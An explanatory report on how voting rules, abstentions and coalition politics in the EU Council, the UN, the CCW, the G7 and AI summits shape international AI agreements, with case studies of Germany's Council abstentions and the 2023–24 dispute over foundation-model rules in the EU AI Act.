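# How coalition politics and abstentions shape international agreements on AI

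## How votes, abstentions and vetoes count in each forum

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, treaties, resolutions and declarations in which governments set common rules or aims for building and using AI systems. Between 2023 and 2026 governments negotiated such texts in several bodies. The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then negotiated changes to it. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, drew up a treaty. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Governments also issued declarations at a series of AI summits, and the United Nations (UN) took up AI in its General Assembly in New York and in weapons talks in Geneva.

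These bodies decide in different ways, and the differences matter most to a government that wants to vote neither yes nor no. An abstention, where a state takes part in a vote but supports neither side, can block a law in Brussels but is not counted in New York. In Geneva delegates usually decide without voting, so a state that holds back can't be told apart from one that agrees. Governments often abstain because ministries or coalition parties disagree and nobody can instruct the ambassador, so they may not mean to harm the text. Germany's coalitions have a long record of abstaining in Brussels for this reason.

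### Qualified majority in Brussels

In the Council of the EU, ministers from the member states pass laws jointly with the European Parliament. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, according to its guide *Qualified majority*. This requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Both thresholds count only votes in favour, so an abstention has the effect of a vote against. A state that has opted out of a policy, such as the euro, does not vote on it, and the thresholds apply only to the remaining states.

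A blocking minority of at least four member states, together representing more than 35% of the EU's population, can stop a proposal by withholding support. The four-state minimum keeps a few large countries from blocking on their own, so if Germany, France and Italy abstained and everyone else voted yes, the law would still pass. Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, put Germany's share of the population at 18.7% and France's at 15.1%. If Ireland (1.15%) and Estonia (0.3%) abstained alongside Germany and France, the four abstentions would cover 35.25% of the population and defeat the law without any votes against it.

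Some subjects, including foreign and security policy, require unanimity, so any state can veto a decision by voting against it. Under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), abstentions do not stop the Council from adopting an act that needs unanimity. A minister's abstention could therefore help to defeat an AI law but would not block a sanctions decision.

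Only ministers cast formal votes, but Coreper, the committee of their countries' ambassadors to the EU, settles most Council positions beforehand. Ambassadors there may give an "indicative vote" so that the presidency (the member state chairing the Council for six months) can judge whether a text is ready, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* (2018) reports that negotiators mainly want to learn whether a blocking minority exists, and that the presidency uses the answer to decide when to put a text forward. A threatened abstention can therefore change a text weeks before ministers vote.

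Von Ondarza and Stürzer examined more than 1,300 public Council votes held between the Lisbon Treaty's entry into force and September 2023. In almost 83% no state voted against, and in 64% every state voted in favour, so close to a fifth of the votes drew abstentions but no opposition. These figures somewhat overstate agreement in the Council, because a presidency that sees a blocking minority will usually keep negotiating instead of calling a vote.

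### Majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, ordinary decisions need a majority of members "present and voting", which Rule 86 defines as those that vote yes or no. Important questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security, need two-thirds of the same group. Members that abstain still count toward the quorum for a decision, which is more than half the membership. In principle, a resolution could pass by two votes to one with the other 190 members present and abstaining.

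Any delegation in the UN General Assembly can request a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice, including abstentions. A government may abstain so that it is listed neither for nor against a resolution. The counting rules are lenient partly because the Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations and have little legal effect.

The UN's weapons talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its members have also used it to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They work by consensus, so a decision passes without a vote if no participant objects. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) notes that one country can therefore block a proposal.

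The consensus rule is mostly custom. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), pointed out that the word "consensus" appears in neither Article 8 of the convention nor the conference rules. Article 8 only requires states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer decisions back to Article 8 and set no voting majority. Caughley argued that this left room to vote on lesser matters, such as which of two rival drafts to take up first, and that having the option to vote, even if unused, leads to a stronger final compromise.

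In practice, CCW members have let the veto extend to procedural decisions. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers, so the states met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons must also work and adopt its report by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

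### The G7 and the summits

The G7 has no charter or voting procedure. Its leaders and ministers publish texts in the name of all seven members, so one government's refusal normally leads to weaker wording or no text. Occasionally the members publish the disagreement instead, as in their 2017 Taormina communiqué, which recorded that the United States could not join the other six on climate change.

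A summit declaration needs no minimum number of signatories. The host government circulates a draft, invited states comment, and each then decides whether to sign. A state that refuses stays out of the declaration but cannot block it. However, the absence of one important state may weaken the declaration much more than the absence of ten minor ones. Signing creates no legal duty. States can also choose whether to join treaties such as the Council of Europe's, but those treaties legally bind the states that ratify them.

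### One proposal under every rule

In a hypothetical case that shows how the forums differ, ten states with a combined population of 100 million consider a text that would require companies to test their most capable AI models before release. States A to F, with 60 million people, support it. States G (17 million), H (12 million) and I (8 million) cannot settle on a position because G's coalition parties disagree, H's ministries disagree, and State I has an election next month. State J, which has 3 million people and is home to the only company that builds such models, opposes the text.

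| Rule | Result if A–F say yes, G–I abstain and J says no | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU, qualified majority | Fails: six states are enough, 60% of the population is not | Any one of G, H, I or J votes yes |
| Council of the EU, unanimity | Fails on J's vote | J abstains |
| General Assembly, simple majority | Passes, 6 to 1 | G, H, I and one supporter all vote no; a 5–5 tie, repeated in a second vote, is a rejection |
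| General Assembly, two-thirds | Passes, 6 to 1 | G, H and I all vote no (6 of 10 falls short) |
| Consensus (G7, CCW) | No decision, because J objects | J stays silent |
| Summit declaration | Issued with six names | Nothing, unless the supporters give up |

Under qualified majority, J has as much leverage as G, a country almost six times its size. If J alone changed its vote, the law would pass even though its supporters would represent only 63% of the population, because G, H and I are only three states and cannot form a blocking minority. Under consensus, G, H and I no longer affect the outcome, and the supporters need to negotiate only with J. The supporters succeed most easily at the summit, but that success may also achieve the least, because the one state where the testing would take place has not signed.

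### Four ideas about why texts end up as they do

Voting rules determine the effect of a government's vote, abstention or veto. Political scientists have written a large literature on why governments make these choices and what other governments will offer to change them, much of it about trade and the environment.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which each government must satisfy its foreign counterparts and its domestic factions at once. He used "win-set" to mean all the international deals that would win approval in a given country, whether through a vote in parliament or the consent of a ministry, a party or a trade union. A deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

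Stricter approval requirements at home can win a state better terms, but they can also make a deal impossible. Suppose two states bargain over how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. X can get anything from 4 upwards approved at home, and Y anything up to 8, so a deal can land between 4 and 8. If Y's parliament then demands a larger majority and Y can accept nothing above 6, the range shrinks to 4–6, which favours Y because it prefers a looser rule. If Y's limit drops to 3, no deal is possible. An article on EU–US trade talks co-written by Meunier applies the same reasoning to the EU, attributing its frequent successes against the US to the way its institutions limit what its negotiators can concede.

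Small win-sets also raise the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, where a government makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never ratified it. In *Why the United States did not become a party*, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) start from two-level theory to examine why.

Putnam argued that a divided government can give foreign negotiators more room to reach a deal than a united one. Suppose a country must choose between deal A, deal B and no deal. If 45% of its factions want A and prefer no deal to B, another 45% want B and prefer no deal to A, and the last 10% prefer either deal to none, then each deal would win 55% in a yes-or-no vote. If instead 90% wanted A and preferred no deal to B, only A could pass. Putnam's main evidence was the Bonn summit of 1978, where the West German chancellor,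 Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national income. Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus but part of his own coalition opposed it, and foreign pressure gave him the political cover he needed.

Nobody can see a win-set in advance. Putnam conceded that "metaphors are not theories" and that a testable version would need a separate account of who holds power at home. Without that account, an analyst can always infer the win-set from the outcome and then use it to explain the outcome.

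George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Tsebelis developed the idea mainly to compare domestic political systems, in which each party in a coalition can be a veto player. Adding veto players can make change harder but never easier, and the further apart their preferred policies are, the fewer changes all of them will accept. A veto player who also controls the agenda can pick the change it prefers from those the others will accept.

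This predicts how likely change is but is much vaguer about its direction. It also assumes that players use their vetoes, which governments sometimes choose not to do. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, recall that in the 1980s Britain could have vetoed a European directive on pollution from large power plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and then it gave way.

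Their title refers to the "law of the least ambitious programme", which Arild Underdal formulated in 1980 from his study of fisheries negotiations. When all significant parties must agree, and each judges the measure only on its own merits, joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept, a result known as a lowest-common-denominator outcome. Underdal acknowledged that arguments, pressure and side-payments (benefits offered in exchange for consent) could move a reluctant state. In 1998 he added that only indispensable states can limit an agreement in this way. Hovi and Sprinz note that large states are not always indispensable, since the Kyoto Protocol came into force without the United States.

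They also list situations in which the law fails. It holds only where decisions require unanimity, which is common but not universal. In a database of environmental regimes that they cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those in actual use. A more serious objection is that Underdal assumed each state goes its own way when talks fail. If a common rule already exists, it stays in force, and the state that most favors it can veto any change. For example, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could veto their removal.

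The order in which the chair presents texts also matters. Suppose two states both prefer either a strong or a weak text to none, but one favours the strong text and the other the weak. If the strong text comes first, the cautious state rejects it, knowing the other will settle for the weak one. If the weak text comes first, the more ambitious state rejects it for the same reason, and the strong text wins. None of this overturns Underdal's law where governments are writing a rule for the first time, as they usually are with AI, but it does suggest that the law will be a poor guide to repealing one.

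The depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states change their conduct, can reduce participation, meaning how many states join and which ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states' good record of complying with treaties was poor evidence of cooperation, because many treaties asked for little that states would not have done anyway. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting and so need enforcement. Governments that fear the obligations or the penalties have more reason to stay out. According to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, states are less likely to agree on penalties for staying out than on penalties for members that break the rules.

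Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the conflict between depth and breadth depends on the assumption that every member must accept the same level of obligation. If obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join with light duties and leave everyone else's intact. His argument is persuasive for a problem like pollution, where most states contribute a share, but it helps much less when the reluctant state is J, because light duties for J would leave the agreement with almost nothing to regulate.

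### Four predictions

These ideas, combined with the voting rules, yield four claims that a real negotiation could contradict.

1. *An abstention's effect comes from the voting rule, not from the abstainer's intent.* EU trade policy offers something close to a controlled comparison. Van Aken (2012), in *Voting in the Council of the European Union*, reports that until 2004 a proposal for anti-dumping duties (tariffs on imports priced unfairly low) needed a simple majority in favour, and abstentions often defeated it. The Council then reversed the rule, so that duties took effect unless a simple majority rejected them within a month. After that, a state that abstained was helping the duties through. The prediction fails if sponsors withdraw or rewrite a UN resolution they had the votes to pass because too many states planned to abstain.

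2. *Divided governments take positions late and lose influence over the text.* Council working parties and committees do most of the drafting before ministers meet, so a government without a position has little to contribute while the wording is still open. Van Aken's evidence is about something slightly different, states that oppose a proposal outright and risk exclusion from further bargaining. Putnam gives good reasons to doubt the prediction altogether, since a government that can point to trouble at home may extract more. Timing ought to separate the two. A constraint that partners know about early can work as a bargaining chip, whereas one that surfaces after the compromise may only cause annoyance. A divided government that spoke late and still got its clauses would count against the prediction.

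3. *Consensus pulls a text to the least willing member.* The evidence to look for is in the drafts. Between the first version and the last, obligations should weaken towards what the most reluctant participant had said it would accept. If a new obligation survives that this participant opposed from start to finish, and nobody paid for its consent, the prediction is wrong. Attempts to remove an existing obligation are a different test, because there consensus should protect the stronger rule.

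4. *Shallower texts gain signatures.* A declaration that drops commitments should attract states that refused an earlier, more demanding one. It would be a clear refutation if a text became more demanding and kept its signatories, or became vaguer and lost them. Comparisons between summits need some care, because the invitation list changes from one host to the next, and so do the governments.

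## Why Germany abstains in the Council of the EU

Germany abstains in the Council when its ministries cannot agree, according to *European policy coordination of the German Federal Government* (2025) by the European Movement Germany (EBD), a network of associations that follows the country's EU policy. Officials in Brussels call this kind of abstention a "German vote". Wimmel's *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) traces the phrase back to at least November 2005, using an interview in the archive of the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung.

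Because an abstention counts against a proposal and Germany is the EU's most populous state, a law is hard to pass when Germany abstains. Wimmel calculates that it can then pass only if the other states that do not support it represent at most 16.28% of the EU's population. Italy, the Netherlands and any one other state would be enough to block it.

### How a cabinet dispute becomes an abstention

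Germany's constitution lets the chancellor set general policy but leaves each minister to run a department independently. Coalition partners divide the ministries, so an EU proposal often goes to a minister from one party while ministers from another also have a say in the German position.

The ministry responsible for the subject drafts instructions for Germany's negotiators. A coordinating ministry then looks for agreement among the other ministries and sends the result to the German mission in Brussels. The Economics Ministry coordinates for Coreper I, where deputy ambassadors deal with the single market, energy and the environment. The Foreign Office coordinates for most of Coreper II, where ambassadors deal with foreign affairs and justice, and the Finance Ministry handles economic and financial matters. *Merz' European Policy-making* (Süß, 2026), a study for the French Institute of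 International Relations (Ifri), notes that neither the Economics Ministry nor the Foreign Office has the final say in a dispute. In France, a secretariat under the prime minister does.

Only the chancellor can overrule a German minister, and chancellors seldom do, because it puts the coalition at risk. Olaf Scholz, who governed from 2021 with his Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP), did so in September 2023. The Greens had refused to support faster asylum procedures at the EU's external borders, and Scholz decided that Germany would support the procedures anyway.

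Most coalition agreements provide for cases where the partners cannot agree. According to Wimmel, they usually require the minister in the Council to abstain. Because an abstention there has the same effect as a no, this rule favours whichever party opposes the law, since that party only has to withhold its agreement.

The practice of abstaining when coalition partners disagree depends on ministers keeping to it. In November 2017 the agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt of the conservative CSU, voted to extend the EU licence for the weedkiller glyphosate over the objection of the Social Democratic environment minister. Germany had abstained until then, and his vote decided the result. A former French official told Süß that France, which had meant to vote the same way as Germany, felt "betrayed".

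While the ministries argue, Germany's negotiators can only enter a reservation to show that Berlin has no position yet and may return to the point. Drafting continues in the Council's working groups, some 150 bodies of national officials that prepare the compromises ministers later adopt. A former senior French diplomat told Süß that at this stage "Germany is nowhere". Germany also misses the chance to circulate its ideas before or just after the Commission publishes a proposal, when other governments could accept them most easily.

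The delay affects other governments too. A German diplomat told Süß that small states such as Slovenia and Malta sometimes instruct their negotiators to "follow the German position – whatever that may be". *Die EU zur Lebensversicherung machen* (Bossong, Lang et al., 2025) argues that because so many partners look to Germany for guidance, its abstentions and late reversals have made some important EU decisions much harder to reach.

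### What the voting records show

Von Ondarza and Stürzer drew their consensus figures from the EU Council Monitor, a database run by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a think tank in Berlin. According to *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, by Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, a script collects every public vote since 2010 from the Council's online register and records whether each state voted yes, voted no, abstained or did not take part. By July 2025 the database held 1,635 votes. The team compared a sample with the register by hand and found no discrepancies.

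Von Ondarza and Stürzer counted a state as outvoted whenever a law passed without its yes vote, so their figures include abstentions. Before it left the EU, the United Kingdom was outvoted most often, 167 times or in 16% of votes, followed by Austria, Germany and the Netherlands. Since Brexit, Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria have been outvoted most often, but over the whole period since 2010 Germany has been outvoted almost as often as Poland or Hungary.

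Wimmel tested whether Germany is unusual by analysing all 1,358 public votes by qualified majority from 2010 to 2023. He left out 115 votes that required unanimity. The average state voted yes 97.2% of the time. His figures for ten of the 28 states are below.

| State | Votes cast | Voted yes | No votes | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 948 | 82.4% | 56 | 111 |
| Hungary | 1,357 | 94.2% | 42 | 37 |
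| Poland | 1,357 | 94.4% | 41 | 35 |
| Austria | 1,358 | 94.6% | 31 | 43 |
| Germany | 1,358 | 95.4% | 28 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 1,358 | 95.8% | 38 | 19 |
| Denmark | 1,235 | 97.2% | 26 | 9 |
| Belgium | 1,358 | 97.4% | 7 | 28 |
| Italy | 1,357 | 98.7% | 11 | 7 |
| France | 1,358 | 99.8% | 1 | 2 |

Germany is not an outlier on these numbers, but Wimmel argues that it did surprisingly badly for a country in its position. It has the most votes, so the Commission has good reason to accommodate it. All its governing parties describe themselves as pro-European, whereas the states that more often voted against proposals had Eurosceptic parties in government or well established in parliament. For decades its coalitions had only two partners (counting the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, as one), and it had no federal minority government in the years he studied. Belgium at times needed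 seven parties to form a government, and Denmark had minority governments throughout the period, yet both abstained less often than Germany.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about a few countries, not on a statistical model that weighs these factors against each other. The numbers are also small, with only six votes in fourteen years separating Germany from the Netherlands. The 28 no votes are poor evidence of a divided government, because a government that votes no has usually agreed on a position but failed to persuade other governments. Only the 35 abstentions, two or three a year, could be "German votes" in the strict sense.

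The subjects of the disputed laws are better evidence of why Germany abstains. Germany did not vote yes in 16% of votes on social policy and employment and 10% of those on the single market, but in under 2% of votes on the economy and finance. It supported every law on research, industry and telecommunications. Wimmel concludes that German parties disagree over how far the state should regulate business, but rarely over European integration itself. Since 2013, every government has combined parties from opposite sides of the debate over regulation. He concedes that this does not explain why other countries with equally mixed coalitions abstain less.

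Mühlböck's *National Governments' Internal Quarrels at the EU Level* uses qualitative and quantitative data and finds that an abstention in the Council can be a sign of a compromise within a government over the national position. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the voting register records how a state voted but not why.

Public votes also understate dissent, because they come at the end. Bochtler and colleagues explain that the Council publishes its votes on final laws but not those on its negotiating position. A government that held up a text for months and then accepted a compromise therefore appears as an ordinary supporter. Failed proposals do not appear in the record. None of the votes that Wimmel examined ended in rejection, since nobody calls a vote without a majority, so his figures omit proposals that failed early because Germany hesitated.

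### Outvoted three times in one week

Between 11 and 15 March 2024, the other governments outvoted Germany on three laws. One covered the rights of people who work through online platforms, and the vote on it was the first public one that Germany and France had lost together. The other two covered supply chains and forced labour, and on both the FDP, the smallest of the three parties in Scholz's coalition, had kept Germany from voting yes. The coalition had agreed to support the AI Act only days before the ambassadors' vote in early February.

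The supply chain directive requires large companies to identify and address human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers. According to Süß, the FDP had accepted the deal that negotiators reached with the European Parliament, then withdrew its support after more than three years of talks. Italy also had objections, and without Germany and Italy there was no qualified majority, so the vote planned for early February did not take place. The threshold for companies then rose from 500 employees and €150 million in turnover to 1,000 employees and €450 million. Italy agreed to support the directive, and the ambassadors approved it on 15 March. When the Council formally adopted it in May, 17 states voted in favour, none voted against, and ten abstained, including Germany. The SWP's consensus rate leaves abstentions aside, so this vote counts as a consensus.

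The FDP had wanted a lighter burden on companies and partly got it, although Germany never voted for the result. Italy received the concessions in exchange for its vote, which was indispensable without Germany's. Wimmel expects this to happen more often. If the Commission cannot count on Germany, it has to offer more to governments such as Italy's or Hungary's, and Berlin has little control over what they ask for.

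The forced labour regulation bans products made with forced labour from the EU market. Christian Lindner, the FDP's leader and Germany's finance minister, objected that it would create too much bureaucracy. Table.Media's *German abstention in decision on forced labor* (2024) reported that 24 of the 27 governments nevertheless voted in favour on 13 March, with Germany, Hungary and Latvia abstaining or voting against. The 24 represented about 79% of the population and did not need to offer Germany anything. They approved the deal negotiators had reached with the Parliament the week before.

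### Abstaining as an honest signal or a bargaining tool

If the coalition parties disagree, an abstention accurately reflects the government's position, though some critics assume that Germany would otherwise have voted yes. The alternative to abstaining may be a minister who votes on a personal preference, as Schmidt did over glyphosate. Mühlböck's finding fits this view, since the abstention may be the compromise itself rather than a failure to find one. The voting rule weakens this defence, because a minister who abstains to avoid taking sides still makes the law harder to pass, and everyone in the cabinet knows that beforehand.

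A threatened abstention can also win concessions. In autumn 2022 the EU institutions agreed to end sales of new cars with combustion engines from 2035, and ministers expected to adopt the law as a formality in March 2023. Germany's transport minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, then demanded a guarantee that cars running only on synthetic fuels could stay on the market. Italy and Poland had already announced their opposition, so there was no majority without Germany, and Sweden, which held the presidency, took the vote off the agenda. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had a study of alternative technologies added to the decision, and Germany voted yes.

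This is a counterexample to the prediction that divided governments lose influence by taking a position late. Germany raised its demand after the negotiations had closed and still won a concession. It succeeded partly because other states were already opposed, which made its vote decisive, and partly because the demand was narrow enough for the Commission to meet without rewriting the law. In the forced labour case, Germany's vote wasn't needed, and its objection achieved nothing.

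The FDP also gained more from the manoeuvre than Germany did, since the SPD and the Greens, who made up most of the government, had favoured the ban as it stood. A French diplomat in Brussels told Süß that the habit of reopening finished deals was a major cause of political instability. If partners expect Germany to make new demands late in negotiations, they have less reason to make concessions to it earlier. Noyan (2023) recalled in *The new German vote* that Scholz's coalition had entered office aiming to end the abstentions of the Merkel years.

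### What Merz changed in Berlin

Friedrich Merz of the Christian Democrats (CDU), who became chancellor in May 2025 in coalition with the SPD, made the same promise. His government put EU business on the agenda of the weekly meeting of state secretaries, the top civil servants in each ministry. Thorsten Frei, the head of the Chancellery, chairs this "EU monitoring" round, which works from a list of disputed proposals and passes those it cannot resolve to the cabinet. Merz also chose Michael Clauß as his Europe adviser. As Germany's ambassador to the EU, Clauß had written to Berlin in January 2023 to warn of the damage the previous coalition's divisions were doing.

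It also helps that the CDU holds three of the coordinating bodies, the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the Economics Ministry, while the SPD has only the Finance Ministry. But the formal division of labour is largely unchanged. In the coalition talks, the CDU and CSU wanted to centralise coordination in the Chancellery, while the SPD wanted fixed deadlines for ministries to agree on a position. Neither side got its way, and the ministry responsible for a subject still has more say than the coordinating ministry.

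Süß interviewed officials, diplomats and parliamentary staff and concluded that disputes between the parties had continued despite the new procedures. Her main example is the Commission's 2025 plan to weaken the supply chain directive. Merz wanted to abolish the directive, but the coalition agreement kept it. The Labour Ministry, which the SPD holds, bypassed the Economics Ministry and took its demands to the German mission in Brussels. Many expected Germany to abstain when the deputy ambassadors voted in July, but its representative said nothing, which a European affairs official told Süß amounted to approval. An abstention would have helped the SPD because it would have counted against weakening the directive. By staying silent, the representative gave the CDU the result it wanted without the SPD's agreement.

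The CDU also bypassed the process. In September 2025 the SPD environment minister, Carsten Schneider, was ready to support an EU target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 90% by 2040, in line with the coalition agreement. The Chancellery backed a postponement so that heads of government could discuss the target first. This moved the question from ministers, who decide by qualified majority, to leaders, who need unanimity. Environment ministers eventually agreed on a looser target. Süß doubts that giving the Chancellery more power is the answer and suggests building up expertise on Europe within each ministry.

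Later assessments are more favourable. In *Deutschland funktioniert in Brüssel besser. Aber wofür?* (2026), published a year after Merz took office, EBD found that Germany was more predictable and openly blocked decisions less often, but saw no strategy behind the improvement. EBD's English summary, *Germany's European Policy Record* (2026), which the Foreign Office sponsored, says that dealing with disputes between ministries earlier helped to avoid "unintended abstentions". Plottka (2026), in *A Sleeping Middle Power*, reports that people close to the process see much better coordination, but criticises Merz for announcing European agreements that don't exist. For example, in October 2025 Merz said that all member states supported the trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur, but the French president could not remember any debate on it.

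No published count yet shows whether abstentions have become rarer. Table.Media's *NGT* (2025) reported the new government's first abstention in December 2025, on looser rules for genetic engineering. The research and agriculture ministries supported the rules, while Schneider called them a serious mistake. Table.Media's *Proxy voting* (2026) reported another in March 2026, on a plan to let members of the European Parliament transfer their votes during maternity leave. Two abstentions in the government's first eleven months is close to the average of two or three a year in Wimmel's data, but his figures cover only final public votes, and the reports may have missed some abstentions.

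## The dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2024

Germany came close to abstaining on the AI Act. For most of January 2024 the parties in Olaf Scholz's coalition could not agree on whether to accept the law, while France looked for partners to block it. The dispute concerned foundation models, general models such as the one behind ChatGPT that companies can adapt to many uses. Since November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the Act. On 2 February 2024 all 27 governments voted for a text that contained such rules.

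### How the models got into the draft

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no provisions on foundation models. It sorted uses of AI by risk, banned a few and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The countries that then chaired the Council each proposed an approach to general-purpose systems, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) recounts. Slovenia proposed that such a system should fall under the Act only once somebody used it for a purpose that the Act covered. France, in the first half of 2022, wanted some duties for any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose, and the Czech Republic proposed applying all the high-risk duties. France helped to write the first duties for general-purpose AI about eighteen months before it tried to remove them.

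ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a stricter version of the AI Act. Its new Article 28b would require providers of foundation models to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

The two versions then went to trilogues, closed meetings in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission turn their drafts into one law. Spain, which held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, negotiated for the governments and needed a mandate from them. On 24 October the negotiators seemed to agree on two tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful, nearly all of them American. Under Spain's draft of 5 November, which set out these tiers, every provider would document what its model could and could not do and show that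 it respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect society as a whole) and undergo audits.

### Three governments change course

When the Council's working party on telecommunications met on Thursday 9 November, officials from the largest states now opposed any rules for foundation models. The next day the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was in the room and told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that on that Friday he would have put the Act's chances at zero or 10% (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

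On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", which is a document that governments circulate without formally tabling it. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in how people apply the technology and not in the technology itself. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and they opposed a two-tier approach.

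The scheme's only compulsory element was that each developer would publish a model card describing the model's size, intended use, known limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and anybody who noticed a breach could report it. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions, but only after studying the failures and assessing the impact of penalties.

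The three-way agreement slowed the negotiations, although Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), had expected it to speed them up. The Parliament's negotiators cancelled their meeting on the following Monday, and Table.Media judged on 21 November that there would be no qualified majority for binding rules. The three countries were only one state short of a blocking minority.

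The Commission had already proposed a compromise on 19 November. Taylor Wessing reports that the text kept the two tiers, put the model cards into law, added non-binding codes of practice and left out sanctions. It also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term the Act now uses. The talks stalled again on 27 November. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the Parliament's side would accept a code of conduct if the Act also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for the riskiest. Spain answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, so the three governments' position was, for the moment, also the Council's.

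### The start-ups behind the change

Two young companies that built foundation models had much to gain from lighter rules: Mistral AI, founded in Paris in spring 2023, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg. Both told their governments that strict rules would leave the market to American firms. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, collected the evidence for this with partner organisations in France and Germany.

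Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Scholz, the economics minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also joined the cabinet's summer retreat in August. In lobby papers that the campaigners obtained, the company asked for rules on AI applications and no rules on models, which is the central argument of the three-state paper.

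Mistral had 22 employees and met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding. Its chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022, when he was still calling for more regulation of AI. France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. He helped start an open letter against the Act that 150 companies signed. Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée. Afterwards Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a decision based on it the next week.

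This is good evidence that the companies had access, but weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind. Others made the same argument. Minutes that the same group published in *Byte by byte* (2023) show that Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The Commission's first proposal was built on the same idea, so a ministry could have arrived at it without Andrulis. The two governments also had their own reasons for wanting a European competitor to OpenAI, and the start-ups gave them an example to point to. Polu's message is the most direct evidence of influence, but it describes a single decision by one president.

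In February 2024, weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green MEPs asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, reported that many participants had noticed the American companies doing less lobbying of their own towards the end. That fits the suspicion, but the companies may simply have seen that a European firm was already making their case.

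### The deal of 8 December

The final trilogue opened on 6 December and took about 37 hours of talks. The negotiators settled the rules for models after about 22 hours and spent most of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. The table compares the three governments' demands with the Act the EU adopted in 2024.

| Demand of 18 November | The Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not models | A separate chapter regulates models |
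| No two-tier system | Two tiers; models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to carry systemic risk |
| A model card as the only mandatory element | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Codes of conduct in place of law | Codes of practice that providers can use to show that they comply with the law |
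| A governance body that could check model cards | An AI Office in the Commission that can demand documents and evaluate models |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting a year after the duties |

The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. A provider above it must also test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risks, but a provider can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier for other reasons, such as its number of users.

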